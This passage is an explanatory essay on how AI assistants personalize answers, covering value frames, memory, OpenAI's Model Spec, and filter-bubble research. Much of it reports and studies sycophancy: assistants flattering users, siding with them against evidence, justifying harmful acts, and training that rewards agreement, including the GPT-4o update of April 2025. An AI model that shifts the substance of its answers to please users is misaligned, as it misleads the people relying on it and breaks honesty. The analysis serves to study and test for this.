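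Suppose a Catholic user asks only about IVF success rates at age 38, and the assistant remembers her religion from an earlier conversation. Many Catholics approve of IVF, and her question is medical. If the assistant opened with Church teaching, it would impose a religious frame she had not requested.

Another user saved the instruction "Answer as a conservative" a year ago and now asks whether the tariffs have helped. The assistant should follow the instruction, but conservatives disagree about tariffs. Some support them because they protect American industry, and others oppose them as taxes that distort trade. The assistant should describe that split and use the same price figures it would give anyone else. A saved instruction can also affect conversations the user did not have in mind, such as his daughter's civics homework on the same account. A brief label, such as "From a conservative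 perspective, as you asked", would remind him of the instruction and alert her to it.

Suppose a user once mentioned her husband's job at a steel mill but never asked the assistant to adapt its answers. When she asks about tariffs, a paragraph on steel jobs is relevant to her, and every sentence in it may be true. But if that paragraph replaces one about factories that pay more for steel, and the overall assessment changes from "mixed" to "mostly positive", the remembered detail has changed the values used to judge tariffs without her being told. A developer could test for this by changing the husband's employer to a factory that buys steel. The examples and their order may reasonably change, but the overall assessment should not. The assistant could also say that it began with steel because of her husband's job, which would let her correct it if that isn't why she's asking. She might, for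 example, be asking for a class she teaches.

### The argument for wide customization

Some people would give users far more control than this. Their argument has three premises. The first is autonomy, meaning that adults are entitled to decide which values they reason from. Readers of a Catholic weekly, for example, are not required to buy a secular one as well. This premise strongly supports changes that users request, but it gives little support to changes that an assistant infers they want, because users have not chosen those.

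The second premise is that people's values differ too much for one default to suit everyone. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that training chatbots on human ratings optimizes for a lowest common denominator and ignores how much people's preferences vary. He is right that a single default will suit some people poorly. But a balanced answer is also a response to disagreement over values, so the premise alone does not show that each user should get a different answer.

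The third premise is distrust of the companies that write the default, which have commercial interests and perhaps political ones. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI itself opposes AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". Gwern goes much further and argues that chatbots serve their owners, who have an incentive to earn money from users through advertising and subscriptions while working to replace those users.

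If all three premises hold, the user should decide how an assistant handles contested questions. Gwern takes this conclusion close to its limit by proposing to replace the universal chatbot with a "guardian angel", a model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences. He argues that storing notes about the user is not enough, because current memory features often hold only simple facts, such as the city where someone lives. His model would keep updating its weights on the person's emails, chats and corrections. When unsure, it would ask a question and train on the answer so that it wouldn't need to ask again.

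He sets three principles for such a system: it should amplify its user rather than replace them, help them develop their own ideals, and never guide them in ways that do not come from them. He calls the third principle "mental sovereignty". He writes that company constitutions and terms of service may have a place elsewhere, but not inside this private tool. He also expects security benefits, since a model with a clearly defined user to serve would have no reason to obey a stranger's instructions hidden in an email.

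Gwern's proposal answers the objection that customization only gives people what they want in the moment. He would treat time spent with the system as something to minimize. He wants the system to ask a few difficult questions a day and to produce work like the user's but of higher quality, which is more ambitious than repeating their opinions.

However, his definition of a person includes beliefs and ideologies as well as values and preferences, which creates a problem for the evidence layer. A model that learns to predict what a user would write about vaccines will learn their factual mistakes along with their moral commitments. Most people want their beliefs to be true, so a faithful emulation would arguably correct these mistakes. That probably works for users who welcome correction, but mental sovereignty seems to leave no grounds for correcting those who do not. The proposal also does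 not fully resolve the distrust that motivates it, because the model would still start from weights that somebody else trained, and Gwern has founded a startup to build such systems.

### Risks that consent does not remove

*Personalisation within bounds* (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, lists benefits and risks of personalized models. The benefits to individuals include efficiency and autonomy. The risks to individuals include the effort of teaching a system one's preferences, over-reliance on it, reinforcement of existing biases, loss of privacy, and profiling that reduces a person to a category. The risks to society include unequal access, polarization, and malicious use.

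Distinguishing individual from societal risks is useful because a user's consent resolves only some objections. A user can knowingly accept the effort and some loss of privacy, but she cannot consent for neighbours who lose a shared account of what the tariffs did, even if each of them freely chose their own version. Unequal access is a clear problem for Gwern's proposal, since he says designers should aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month.

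The taxonomy identifies possible harms but does not measure how often they occur, so it cannot show that the risks of personalization outweigh the benefits. Kirk and colleagues suggest that laws set the outer limits on personalization, companies add their own restrictions within those limits, and users tailor what remains.

### Choosing a political frame openly

In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andy Hall accepts that people will want political answers from a particular standpoint, but wants them to choose it openly. Writing shortly after the White House issued its December 2025 guidance on AI for federal agencies, he worried that companies would use its exception for partisan judgements that users prompt, and would guess what each user wants. Someone who asks about medical treatment for transgender minors might get an answer that suits her past conversations and omits why several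 European countries have tightened their guidelines, without knowing that anything was left out.

Hall argues that a user's intent is a poor guide in politics because people may be ambivalent, angry or testing a position. He built a simple app that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of ideological ones. He also sketched three designs for real chatbots. An assistant could add an invitation to read a particular side's analysis, but users may ignore it. It could show two answers side by side, which exposes everyone to disagreement, but users would have more to read and somebody would have to pick the two sides. Or users could choose a political persona in advance, but this would be a nuisance for people who rarely discuss politics, and users might later forget which persona they had picked.

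Whoever writes a menu also decides which positions it includes. One reader of Hall's post asked why the app offered options such as "Libertarian" and "MAGA" but not "Social Democrat", "Green" or old-school Republican. Hall suggests that political groups could help write the personas, or outsiders could offer them in a marketplace. He leaves open whether people learn more from an explicit choice than from quiet personalization, and how much less they would use a product that made them choose. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes an AI assistant.

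His approach fits the value-frame row of the table well. It is less useful for evidence, because a persona based on a party's speeches may repeat the party's false claims. If a "MAGA" answer and a "Green" answer gave different figures for import prices, the user could not tell from the labels which figure was right and would have to check them herself.

### The puzzle of separate answers

Approval from both sides is also an unreliable measure of neutrality when each side gets a separate answer. In the study by Stray and colleagues, answers written from a group's own side scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals, while balanced answers scored 0.68 and 0.69. A company that correctly guessed each user's politics and sent the matching answer would therefore get higher approval from both sides than one that sent everyone the balanced answer, with the same 0.01 gap between the sides.

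The definition avoids this result because it compares single answers that both sides read. That condition needs its own justification, and the best one is that people may also care what the assistant tells everyone else. Suppose a conservative's approval of the whole system gives weight *w* to the answer that liberals receive. Conservatives rated the liberal answers 0.47, so their approval of the system would be:

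(1 − w) × 0.74 + w × 0.47

This falls below the balanced answer's 0.68 once *w*, the weight a person gives the other side's answer, exceeds about 0.22. The threshold is the same for liberals. Participants rated one answer at a time, so the study cannot show how much weight they would give the other side's answer.

The puzzle may also be less serious than these ratings suggest. In research by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats leaned toward left-wing answers and Republicans toward right-wing ones, but both groups liked neutral answers best. Hall thinks people may want neutrality when they think it over but also enjoy hearing their own views. If so, a company that tracks only immediate ratings could move toward separate answers that its users would reject on reflection.

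### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec handles customization by ranking instructions. If two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. The examples below come from the October 2025 edition, but Mowshowitz reports that the ranking is essentially unchanged in the current edition.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
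| Root | OpenAI's published rules | Nothing | Give identical work the same mark whether the student is Mike or Maria |
| System | OpenAI | Root rules | Use the preset voice |
| Developer | Companies building on the model, or OpenAI's defaults | Root and system rules | Answer only in metric units |
| User | The user, or OpenAI's defaults | Explicit instructions from the user, and anything higher | Take an objective point of view |
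| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults | Explicit instructions or hints in the context | Avoid swearing |

Delivery mostly belongs at the guideline level, where a user's implied preferences can override the default. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, has implicitly permitted swearing. Hints can also show which information is relevant. If someone asks for "the Giants" roster, the model would normally have to consider teams in San Francisco, New York and Tokyo, but a saved memory that the user supports San Francisco can settle which one to describe.

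Objectivity is a user-level rule, so the instruction "Answer as a conservative" overrides it, but the fact that a user's husband works at a steel mill does not. A harder case is a question that begins, "As a conservative, I'd like to know whether the tariffs have helped." The user may want a conservative analysis or may only be introducing himself. The rule favours a balanced answer, perhaps with an offer to give the conservative case. Mowshowitz complains that the model learns little about difficult cases from many of the new edition's examples because their answers are obvious; it would learn more from an example like this one.

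OpenAI also promised in 2025 that, in its own consumer products, customization and personalization would never override anything above the guideline level. Taken literally, this would forbid a user from asking ChatGPT for a conservative answer, which the objectivity rule explicitly allows. The promise probably covers only changes made by OpenAI or by features such as memory, but the wording is unclear. Mowshowitz finds this and the other high-level commitments unchanged in the new edition.

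The 2025 disclosure rules were also uneven. When a developer required metric units and a user asked for the distance to the sun in miles, the model had to say that it could not answer in miles. But it did not have to reveal that a developer had given it a position on affirmative action. This is partly because the request for miles openly conflicted with the developer's instruction, but a hidden political position can mislead someone far more than a missing conversion. OpenAI set a stricter rule for ChatGPT, barring outsiders' customization from introducing biases or omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

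Honesty was also a user-level rule, so the evidence in an answer was not fully protected from the user's preferences. A user writing satire could ask for invented government statistics, which OpenAI did not count as lying because the user would not expect them to be true. That reasoning does not cover readers who later see the figures outside the satire.

### Using memories and context

The edition of 29 October 2026 adds a section on context. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), this section gives the most direct guidance so far on adapting to inferred preferences. The model should not use a memory merely because it has one. It should first weigh the benefit against the risk that the memory is out of date, that the model has misunderstood it, or that the wrong person will see it. A request made in one setting does not become a lasting preference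 unless the user says so.

The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. If it remembers that a user asked about Catholic teaching, for example, it should not conclude that the user is Catholic. Under the new rules, an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be serious, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an assistant pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when the payee's bank details have changed.

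According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI prefers the model to work context into its answers silently or naturally where it can. This makes sense for delivery and most matters of relevance. A user who has mentioned a peanut allergy does not need to be reminded of that conversation with every recipe. On political questions, the rule that context cannot override objectivity should prevent the model from silently changing the frame, but it is less clear whether the rule also prevents it from silently changing the emphasis, as in the steel mill case.

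The new section does let users check. According to Cornelißen, it says users should never have to wonder whether personalization made their answer worse, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. In May 2026, OpenAI also introduced "memory sources", a control that shows users some of the saved memories and past chats behind an answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Because the list is incomplete, a user could read it and still miss the detail that changed her answer.

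### What people want and what chatbots do

The best evidence on which adaptations people want comes from *Personalization Double Binds*, which reports two studies that Wang, Beeghly and colleagues ran in April and May 2025. In a survey, 1,200 Americans each considered 20 of 60 typical requests and said whether they would want a personalized answer. Two-thirds wanted one when asking what to cook for dinner, but only 21% did when asking for computer code. Participants wanted personalization for 48% of subjective requests and 34% of objective ones, and more often for travel and jobs than for law and technology.

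That pattern roughly fits the four layers, since people were less keen on tailoring when a question had a correct answer. But the survey had no question about which part of the answer should change. Someone who wanted a personalized health answer may have wanted simpler language or advice for her age, but probably not different facts.

In the other study, 800 people asked their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts 13 standard questions and sent back the answers. Seven of the questions asked for recommendations that the survey also covered. Wang and colleagues measured personalization as the share of a user's recommendations that fell outside the five most common ones. By this measure, the chatbots generally personalized more than people wanted, except for cuisines and dating apps. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 users, and Ethiopian food to four.

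The measure probably overstates personalization, because a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary by chance. The Princeton researchers repeated each question to allow for this, but Wang and colleagues did not. Their comparisons between groups are more reliable. Most differences by race or gender were too small to distinguish from chance, although both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women. Gemini's suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods also differed by gender, which could raise legal questions.

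Stating an identity outright had a much stronger effect. When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am" followed by a racial group to a request for films, GPT recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user. It recommended the film to only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black. An explicit cue can lead a model to adapt far more than the user intended, so even a requested change needs some restraint.

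Black participants worried more than white participants about both generic and stereotyped answers, as did women compared with men. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because without personalization these users get answers that suit other people, and with it they are exposed to assumptions about their group.

Users also had little reliable information about what their assistants were doing. The study found that 68% of ChatGPT users did not know it kept an editable bank of memories. When users had put their names in their custom instructions, ChatGPT still answered that it did not have the name 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced those in the study, but the result shows why asking a model how it used someone's information may not be enough. A record kept by the software, such as a complete version of "memory sources", would be a better check.

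People also struggled to write general rules for personalization. When Wang and colleagues asked participants to instruct a chatbot on when to personalize, 22% said not to do it for work, 9% said to do it only for work, and many wrote vague instructions such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". Their general rules did not always match what they wanted for individual questions, which is a problem for any policy that relies on standing instructions. A librarian avoids this problem by asking about the request at hand. An assistant could likewise ask the woman whose husband is a steelworker whether she wants to know about his industry or the whole country.

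## When adapting to a user becomes sycophancy

A fact about a user, such as her husband's job, can help an assistant decide what to include in an answer about tariffs. But her belief that the tariffs worked does not make it more likely that they did, so an assistant that shifts its answer toward that belief is being sycophantic. Users rarely notice sycophancy in their own conversations because they never see the answer that someone with the opposite opinion would have received.

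### A substitution test

Researchers can compare both answers. They keep the question the same, change only the opinion that the user signals, and check whether the substance changes. For a conclusion C, the size of the shift is:

S = P(C | user signals belief in C) − P(C | user signals disbelief in C)

P is the share of answers that reach the conclusion when the researchers send the same message many times. Suppose a developer asks an assistant whether the tariffs have raised the price of imported furniture, 100 times adding "I'm sure they have", 100 times adding "I'm sure they haven't", and 100 times giving no opinion. The assistant answers yes 92, 61 and 85 times, respectively. The shift is 0.92 − 0.61 = 0.31, or 31 percentage points. With this many runs, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 12 points.

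Compared with runs where the user gave no opinion, doubters moved the answer by 24 points and believers by only 7, partly because the assistant already said yes 85% of the time and had little room to increase.

A score of zero does not mean an assistant is accurate, because one that always gave the same wrong answer would also score zero. Developers should also check whether the assistant states its conclusions with different confidence to different users. For example, it might tell believers "prices rose" and doubters "critics say prices rose", which is arguably the same conclusion stated less confidently.

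Courtesy changes the tone of an answer but not its substance. If a user doubts that prices rose, an assistant can say that his view is understandable, since some shops delayed their increases, and still tell him that prices rose. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts flattery with empathy, which requires understanding another person's situation. It also notes that flattery need not include a false statement, because it can exaggerate a partial truth or leave out a fault. An assistant that replaces bad news with kind words has therefore changed the substance of its answer. Presenting one viewpoint at a user's explicit request is not sycophancy, because she knows that she is getting one side.

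An assistant should change its answer when the user gives it a good reason. If a user who doubts its answer supplies official figures showing that furniture prices fell, it should take them into account. To tell a justified change from a sycophantic one, a developer can reply with the figures in some runs and only "Are you sure?" in others. An assistant that backs down equally often in both cases is not responding to the figures. This is harder to judge when users have first-hand knowledge. A furniture importer's belief about the current duty is some evidence of what the duty is, but a stranger's certainty about national prices is almost no evidence of what those prices are.

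### Questions without an agreed answer

In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues rank questions by how easily sycophancy can go unnoticed. They consider the risk lowest for objective questions, where a developer can check the answer. It is higher for ambiguous ones, where a model can emphasise whatever suits the user, and highest for subjective ones. They also ask whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic if the question has no true answer.

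An answer can be sycophantic even when it contains no factual error. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the country's tariffs each ask whether to keep them, and the assistant tells each user that they are right on balance. A developer can't mark either verdict as factually wrong, but since only the users' opinions differed, at least one verdict is based solely on the user's opinion. The substitution test, which swaps one opinion for the other, still reveals the change. The developer must decide separately what the answer should have been and how much variation in emphasis to allow.

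An assistant's expressed confidence can shift in the same way. Tolety and colleagues warn that a model may sound certain to a confident user and doubtful to a hesitant one, regardless of the evidence. An assistant asked whether tariffs will bring back factory jobs could give both users the same forecast and still mislead one of them about how reliable that forecast is.

Du and colleagues distinguish three types of sycophancy:

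- informational, such as agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia;
- cognitive, such as agreeing with a student that one failed exam has ruined her future;
- affective, such as telling someone furious at a colleague that anyone would be just as angry.

The test works best for the first type. The student's prediction is uncertain, but a developer can compare the assistant's reply with what it tells a student who is calm about the same result. Affective sycophancy is the hardest to test for, because the assistant should reply differently to an angry person than to a calm one. A developer could let the sympathy vary and check only whether the assistant describes the colleague's actions the same way.

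### How training rewards agreement

Du and colleagues attribute an assistant's flattery to its training data, training objectives and design. It can therefore arise even if nobody at the company intends it, whereas a human usually flatters to get something.

Human ratings are one source of sycophancy. Suppose that when two answers seem equally accurate, 57% of the time raters choose the one that agrees with the user. A reward model that learns this preference scores the agreeable answer ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28 points, higher.

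The assistant's final training then amplifies this advantage. If *β* is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model and Δr is the advantage in score, training that fully reached its objective would have this effect:

odds of agreeing afterwards = odds of agreeing before × e^(Δr/β)

With *β* at 0.1, the odds grow about seventeenfold. An assistant that agreed with users in half its answers would then agree in 94% of them. Actual training is messier, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the assistant.

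Accuracy can offset this effect if raters recognise it. Raters can look up furniture prices, for example, and if they strongly prefer the correct answer, that preference will outweigh the bonus for agreement. But when they read one person's account of a quarrel with her sister, they can't check it, so agreement may well decide which answer they prefer.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found evidence of this process. In a large set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The assistants of the time often abandoned correct answers when users asked whether they were sure. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) reviews later studies,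 which found that models agree more often when users state their opinion at the start than when they object afterwards. Models also agree more with a belief introduced by "I believe" than with the same belief attributed to someone else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

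OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

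Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because people who enjoy agreement tend to rate an agreeable model highly.

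OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It also promised users more control, including a choice of personalities. This helps people who want a blunter or warmer tone, but those most at risk from flattery may choose the most flattering personality.

*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, points out that the update also broke OpenAI's own rules. In the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI had already told the assistant not to "just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)", and allowed it to push back politely when a request went against the user's interests. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI came close to the substitution test by saying that the factual parts of an answer should not depend on how the user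 phrases the question, and that the assistant should not change its position solely to agree.

The current edition, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI also had a written rule in April 2025, but it had no release test that would have shown the model was breaking that rule.

### How often assistants side with the user

In March 2026 *Science* published a study by a Stanford-led team including Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky. They gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared the answers with what people had written. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study, reports that people approved of the advice seeker's conduct in 39% of cases and that the models did so 49 percentage points more often. Some English-language reports wrote "49% more often", which would put the models' approval rate at only about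 58%. Lee's reading fits the other figures better, since one of Meta's Llama models approved in 94% of cases, 55 points more than people did.

The team also used about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Most commenters had blamed the writer of each story, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also justified harmful or illegal conduct, such as forging documents, in 47% of the relevant cases.

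Reddit commenters are not an authority on ethics and may be too harsh on strangers. A developer could avoid relying on them by also presenting the quarrel from the other person's side. If one roommate complains about dirty dishes and the other complains about nagging, an assistant that tells each of them they did nothing wrong is being sycophantic to at least one, whoever is right.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic's study of its own users' conversations, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. It described these two subjects as exceptions. Neither subject has many agreed answers, which fits the ranking by Tolety and colleagues. Anthropic and the Stanford team counted different things, so Anthropic's lower percentages are not evidence that assistants have improved.

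### What stored context adds

Most tests of sycophancy start with an empty conversation, but many people use assistants that have weeks of stored context. Jain and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Penn State, recruited 38 American college students to use GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions over two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from the same Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" In all ten cases, commenters had blamed the writer. Another model judged the answers and counted one as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong. Its judgements matched the majority view of three human raters in 81.5% of a sample.

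Each model answered without context and with three kinds of context: the student's own conversations, a short memory profile that a model had extracted from them, and unrelated conversations containing nothing about the student. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
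|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No increase reported | No significant change | No significant change |

Memory profiles had the largest effect in three models, although they contained much less text than the conversations. Each profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Two other results support that explanation. Unrelated conversations also made some models more agreeable, and how well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. The models apparently became more agreeable in general, without working out what each student wanted to hear.

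Political answers followed a different pattern. The researchers asked GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one policy the government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including trade. Students rated how closely the answers matched their own views on a four-point scale, without knowing which answers had drawn on their conversations. Access to the conversations made no significant difference by itself. Answers moved toward a student's politics only when the model could infer them correctly from the conversations. When it inferred them very accurately, the match was about a quarter to half a point closer than when it could not infer them.

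The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude's in 45%. Most had used the chatbot mainly for coursework and everyday advice, so people who discuss politics more often might see more mirroring. Live accounts also have their own memory systems, and their political slant needs to be measured separately.

The study was small, and every student had talked to the same model. The researchers made their own memory profiles, which may work differently from commercial ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, was the only one that neither the students' conversations nor the memory profiles affected. Developers may therefore be able to keep memory without making models agree with users more.

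Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by comparing answers written with and without context. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* adds that a chatbot could flag answers in which it agrees too much. For a question about furniture prices, the software could draft one answer with the memory profile and one without it, then check that both reach the same conclusion. That would roughly double the cost of the answer, so a company might do it only for medical, financial and political questions.

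### Effects on the people who get agreement

Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments on people, with 2,405 participants in the published version. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes two of them. In the first, participants read an exchange about an imagined conflict, and in the second, they discussed a conflict with a live chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies were 28% less willing to repair the relationship than those who got other replies in the first experiment, and 10% less willing in the second. The second figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because those participants talked with the chatbot themselves.

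According to Lee, people also became more certain that they were right after a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants still rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Du and colleagues propose that an assistant can reduce the harm by asking users to consider other explanations, but they have not tested this. They also expect personal details to make flattery more harmful. In their example, a user who wants to put all his retirement savings into one cryptocurrency will find praise more persuasive if it mentions his expertise in finance.

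*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' political opinions more extreme and participants more certain of them, while a chatbot that challenged participants had the opposite effect. The change in opinions came mainly from one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversations enjoyable. A company that removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts would therefore leave the more serious problem in place.

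Both teams compared chatbots they had set up to behave differently. Their results show what strong sycophancy can do in one sitting, but not how much an ordinary assistant changes its users over a year.

Tolety and colleagues consider it too optimistic to expect the market to solve the problem through users leaving assistants that mislead them, since users often cannot tell helpful adaptation from an echo of their own views. The experiments support them. Rathje's participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, so a company that asked each user whether the assistant was fair could reward flattery. Stray and colleagues' test of neutrality is less vulnerable to this, because people on both sides rate the same answer.

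### The patron with a theory

Librarians often meet patrons who have already reached a conclusion. The *ALA Code of Ethics* promises "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests", which rules out both flattering a patron's theory and sneering at it. Suppose a patron wants articles proving that foreign steel closed the local mill, and the librarian finds a newspaper report that attributes the closure to imports and a company filing that attributes it to an outdated furnace. If she gives him only the newspaper report, he leaves satisfied but misinformed. She should give him both documents, but she does not have to tell him why the mill closed.

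An assistant usually has to go further, because its user may ask, "So it was the imports?" It should say that the sources disagree and explain which has better evidence, even if the user has just mentioned that his grandfather lost his job there. It can be gentle about the grandfather without changing the explanation. Other people are also less likely to notice if the assistant flatters him. Someone nearby might overhear a librarian, but Du and colleagues point out that conversations with AI usually have no bystanders.

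### Is firm correction a viewpoint?

One objection is that an assistant that resists its users imposes its developer's views on them. Someone has to decide which claims are settled enough to correct, and experts have sometimes been wrong, as the World Health Organization was about the airborne spread of COVID-19. A user who doubts an official claim may want help thinking it through and get a lecture instead. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the current Model Spec warns of a related danger, that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants.

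To avoid sycophancy, an assistant must give people with different opinions the same substance, but it need not correct everyone. That can mean giving a balanced account of whether steel jobs are worth higher prices, or figures with a date and source on whether furniture prices rose. OpenAI takes a similar approach to decisions. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user still decides whether to send it.

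The objection is stronger when the assistant's default answer is slanted. An assistant that is biased against tariffs and never changes its answer to please a user would pass the substitution test while giving every user the same slant. Reducing sycophancy could even make this worse, because tariff supporters would no longer get the agreement that had partly hidden the slant. Developers therefore need to test the default answer separately for accuracy and balance.

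If a developer overcorrects by penalising agreement too heavily in training, the assistant may start disputing true claims. The substitution test would then give a negative score, because the assistant would tell believers less often than doubters that furniture prices had risen. The user's opinion would still change the answer, but in the opposite direction.

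## Whether tailored answers create filter bubbles

An assistant that agrees too readily with one user misleads that user. If it does the same for millions of people who disagree with each other, it may also leave them with different accounts of the same events. This worry is usually described with the term "filter bubble", which means the narrower range of information people get when a system automatically tailors it to them, often without their knowledge. The worry began with search engines and social media, so researchers had tested it for years before anyone applied it to AI assistants.

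### Pariser's argument

Eli Pariser, an American activist who had worked for the liberal advocacy group MoveOn, popularized the term with his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. An extract from the book, *How the net traps us all in our own little bubbles* (Pariser, 2011), dates the problem to 4 December 2009, when Google began personalizing search results for everyone, including people who had not logged in. Google used 57 signals, such as location, browser and earlier searches, to guess which pages a person would click.

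In spring 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One friend's first page of results included links about the spill, while the other's showed investment information and nothing about the spill except an advertisement from BP. The second friend was not a stockbroker and had no idea why she got those results.

His argument has four premises:

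1. Systems tailor what they show to each person.
2. Tailoring narrows the range of information that the person sees.
3. The person does not notice.
4. The person's beliefs, or the country's politics, suffer.

Pariser defends the third premise by comparing Google with partisan television. People who turn on Fox News have chosen it and can guess how its editors lean, but they never chose Google's filter and cannot see what assumptions about them it is based on. Fox viewers also see the same programs as each other, while each person in a filter bubble sees a different selection.

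His fourth premise concerns both individuals and democracy. He thinks people can get stuck in a "you-loop", where their past clicks determine what they see next. He also borrows the political scientist Robert Putnam's distinction between bonding, which strengthens ties within a group, and bridging, which connects different groups. He thinks personalization produces much bonding and little bridging. Nieman Reports' *Links that Bind Us* quotes his view that "Democracy requires a reliance on shared facts".

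The BP story supports the first premise better than the second. Both friends were educated, left-leaning women from the north-eastern United States, so political differences probably don't explain why their results differed. Each also searched only once, and search results can vary for reasons unrelated to the person searching.

### What researchers found in search and social media

Measuring personalization requires subtracting that ordinary variation. In 2013, a team led by Aniko Hannak published a method that compared real users' results with those of a control account sending the same query, and used a second control account to measure how much results differed without personalization. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), a longer version of the study, reports that personalization changed 11.7% of results for 200 Google users and 15.8% for 100 Bing users. For Google, that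 is about one link on a page of ten results. The rate varied widely between queries, and much of the personalization the team could explain came from a user's location.

Some estimates are much higher. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) cites a study of academic searches in which only 53% of results appeared in both personalized and unpersonalized searches. But the researchers in that study removed personalization with tools such as Tor, which hides a user's location, so their figure probably includes the effect of appearing to search from somewhere else. *Evaluating Web Search Engines Results for Personalization and User Tracking* (2022) describes tests that fit this explanation: switching personalization on or off made little difference to the results, but searching through Tor shifted them away from Australia, where the searchers were. Local results help people find nearby services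 such as plumbers, and they do little to separate what liberals and conservatives in the same neighborhood see.

Ronald Robertson and colleagues tested the second premise in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They recorded the search results Google showed volunteers during the American elections of 2018 and 2020, and which news sites the volunteers visited. People chose more partisan and less reliable news than Google had shown them, so their range of news narrowed mostly through their own choices.

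The best evidence on the fourth premise comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, Facebook's owner, around the 2020 election and published in 2023. In one, they gave some users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one for three months. Those users spent less time on Facebook and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In another, with more than 23,000 users, they showed some participants about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. This had no measurable effect on polarization either, although such sources supplied about half of what a typical user saw.

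These experiments lasted three months at the end of a bitter campaign, which is a short time to change opinions people have held for years. Meta had also temporarily changed its feed to reduce misinformation during part of the study. And the experiments cannot show what would have happened if Facebook had never personalized anything. But they are evidence against the simple version of Pariser's claim, that changing the algorithm would soon bring people closer together.

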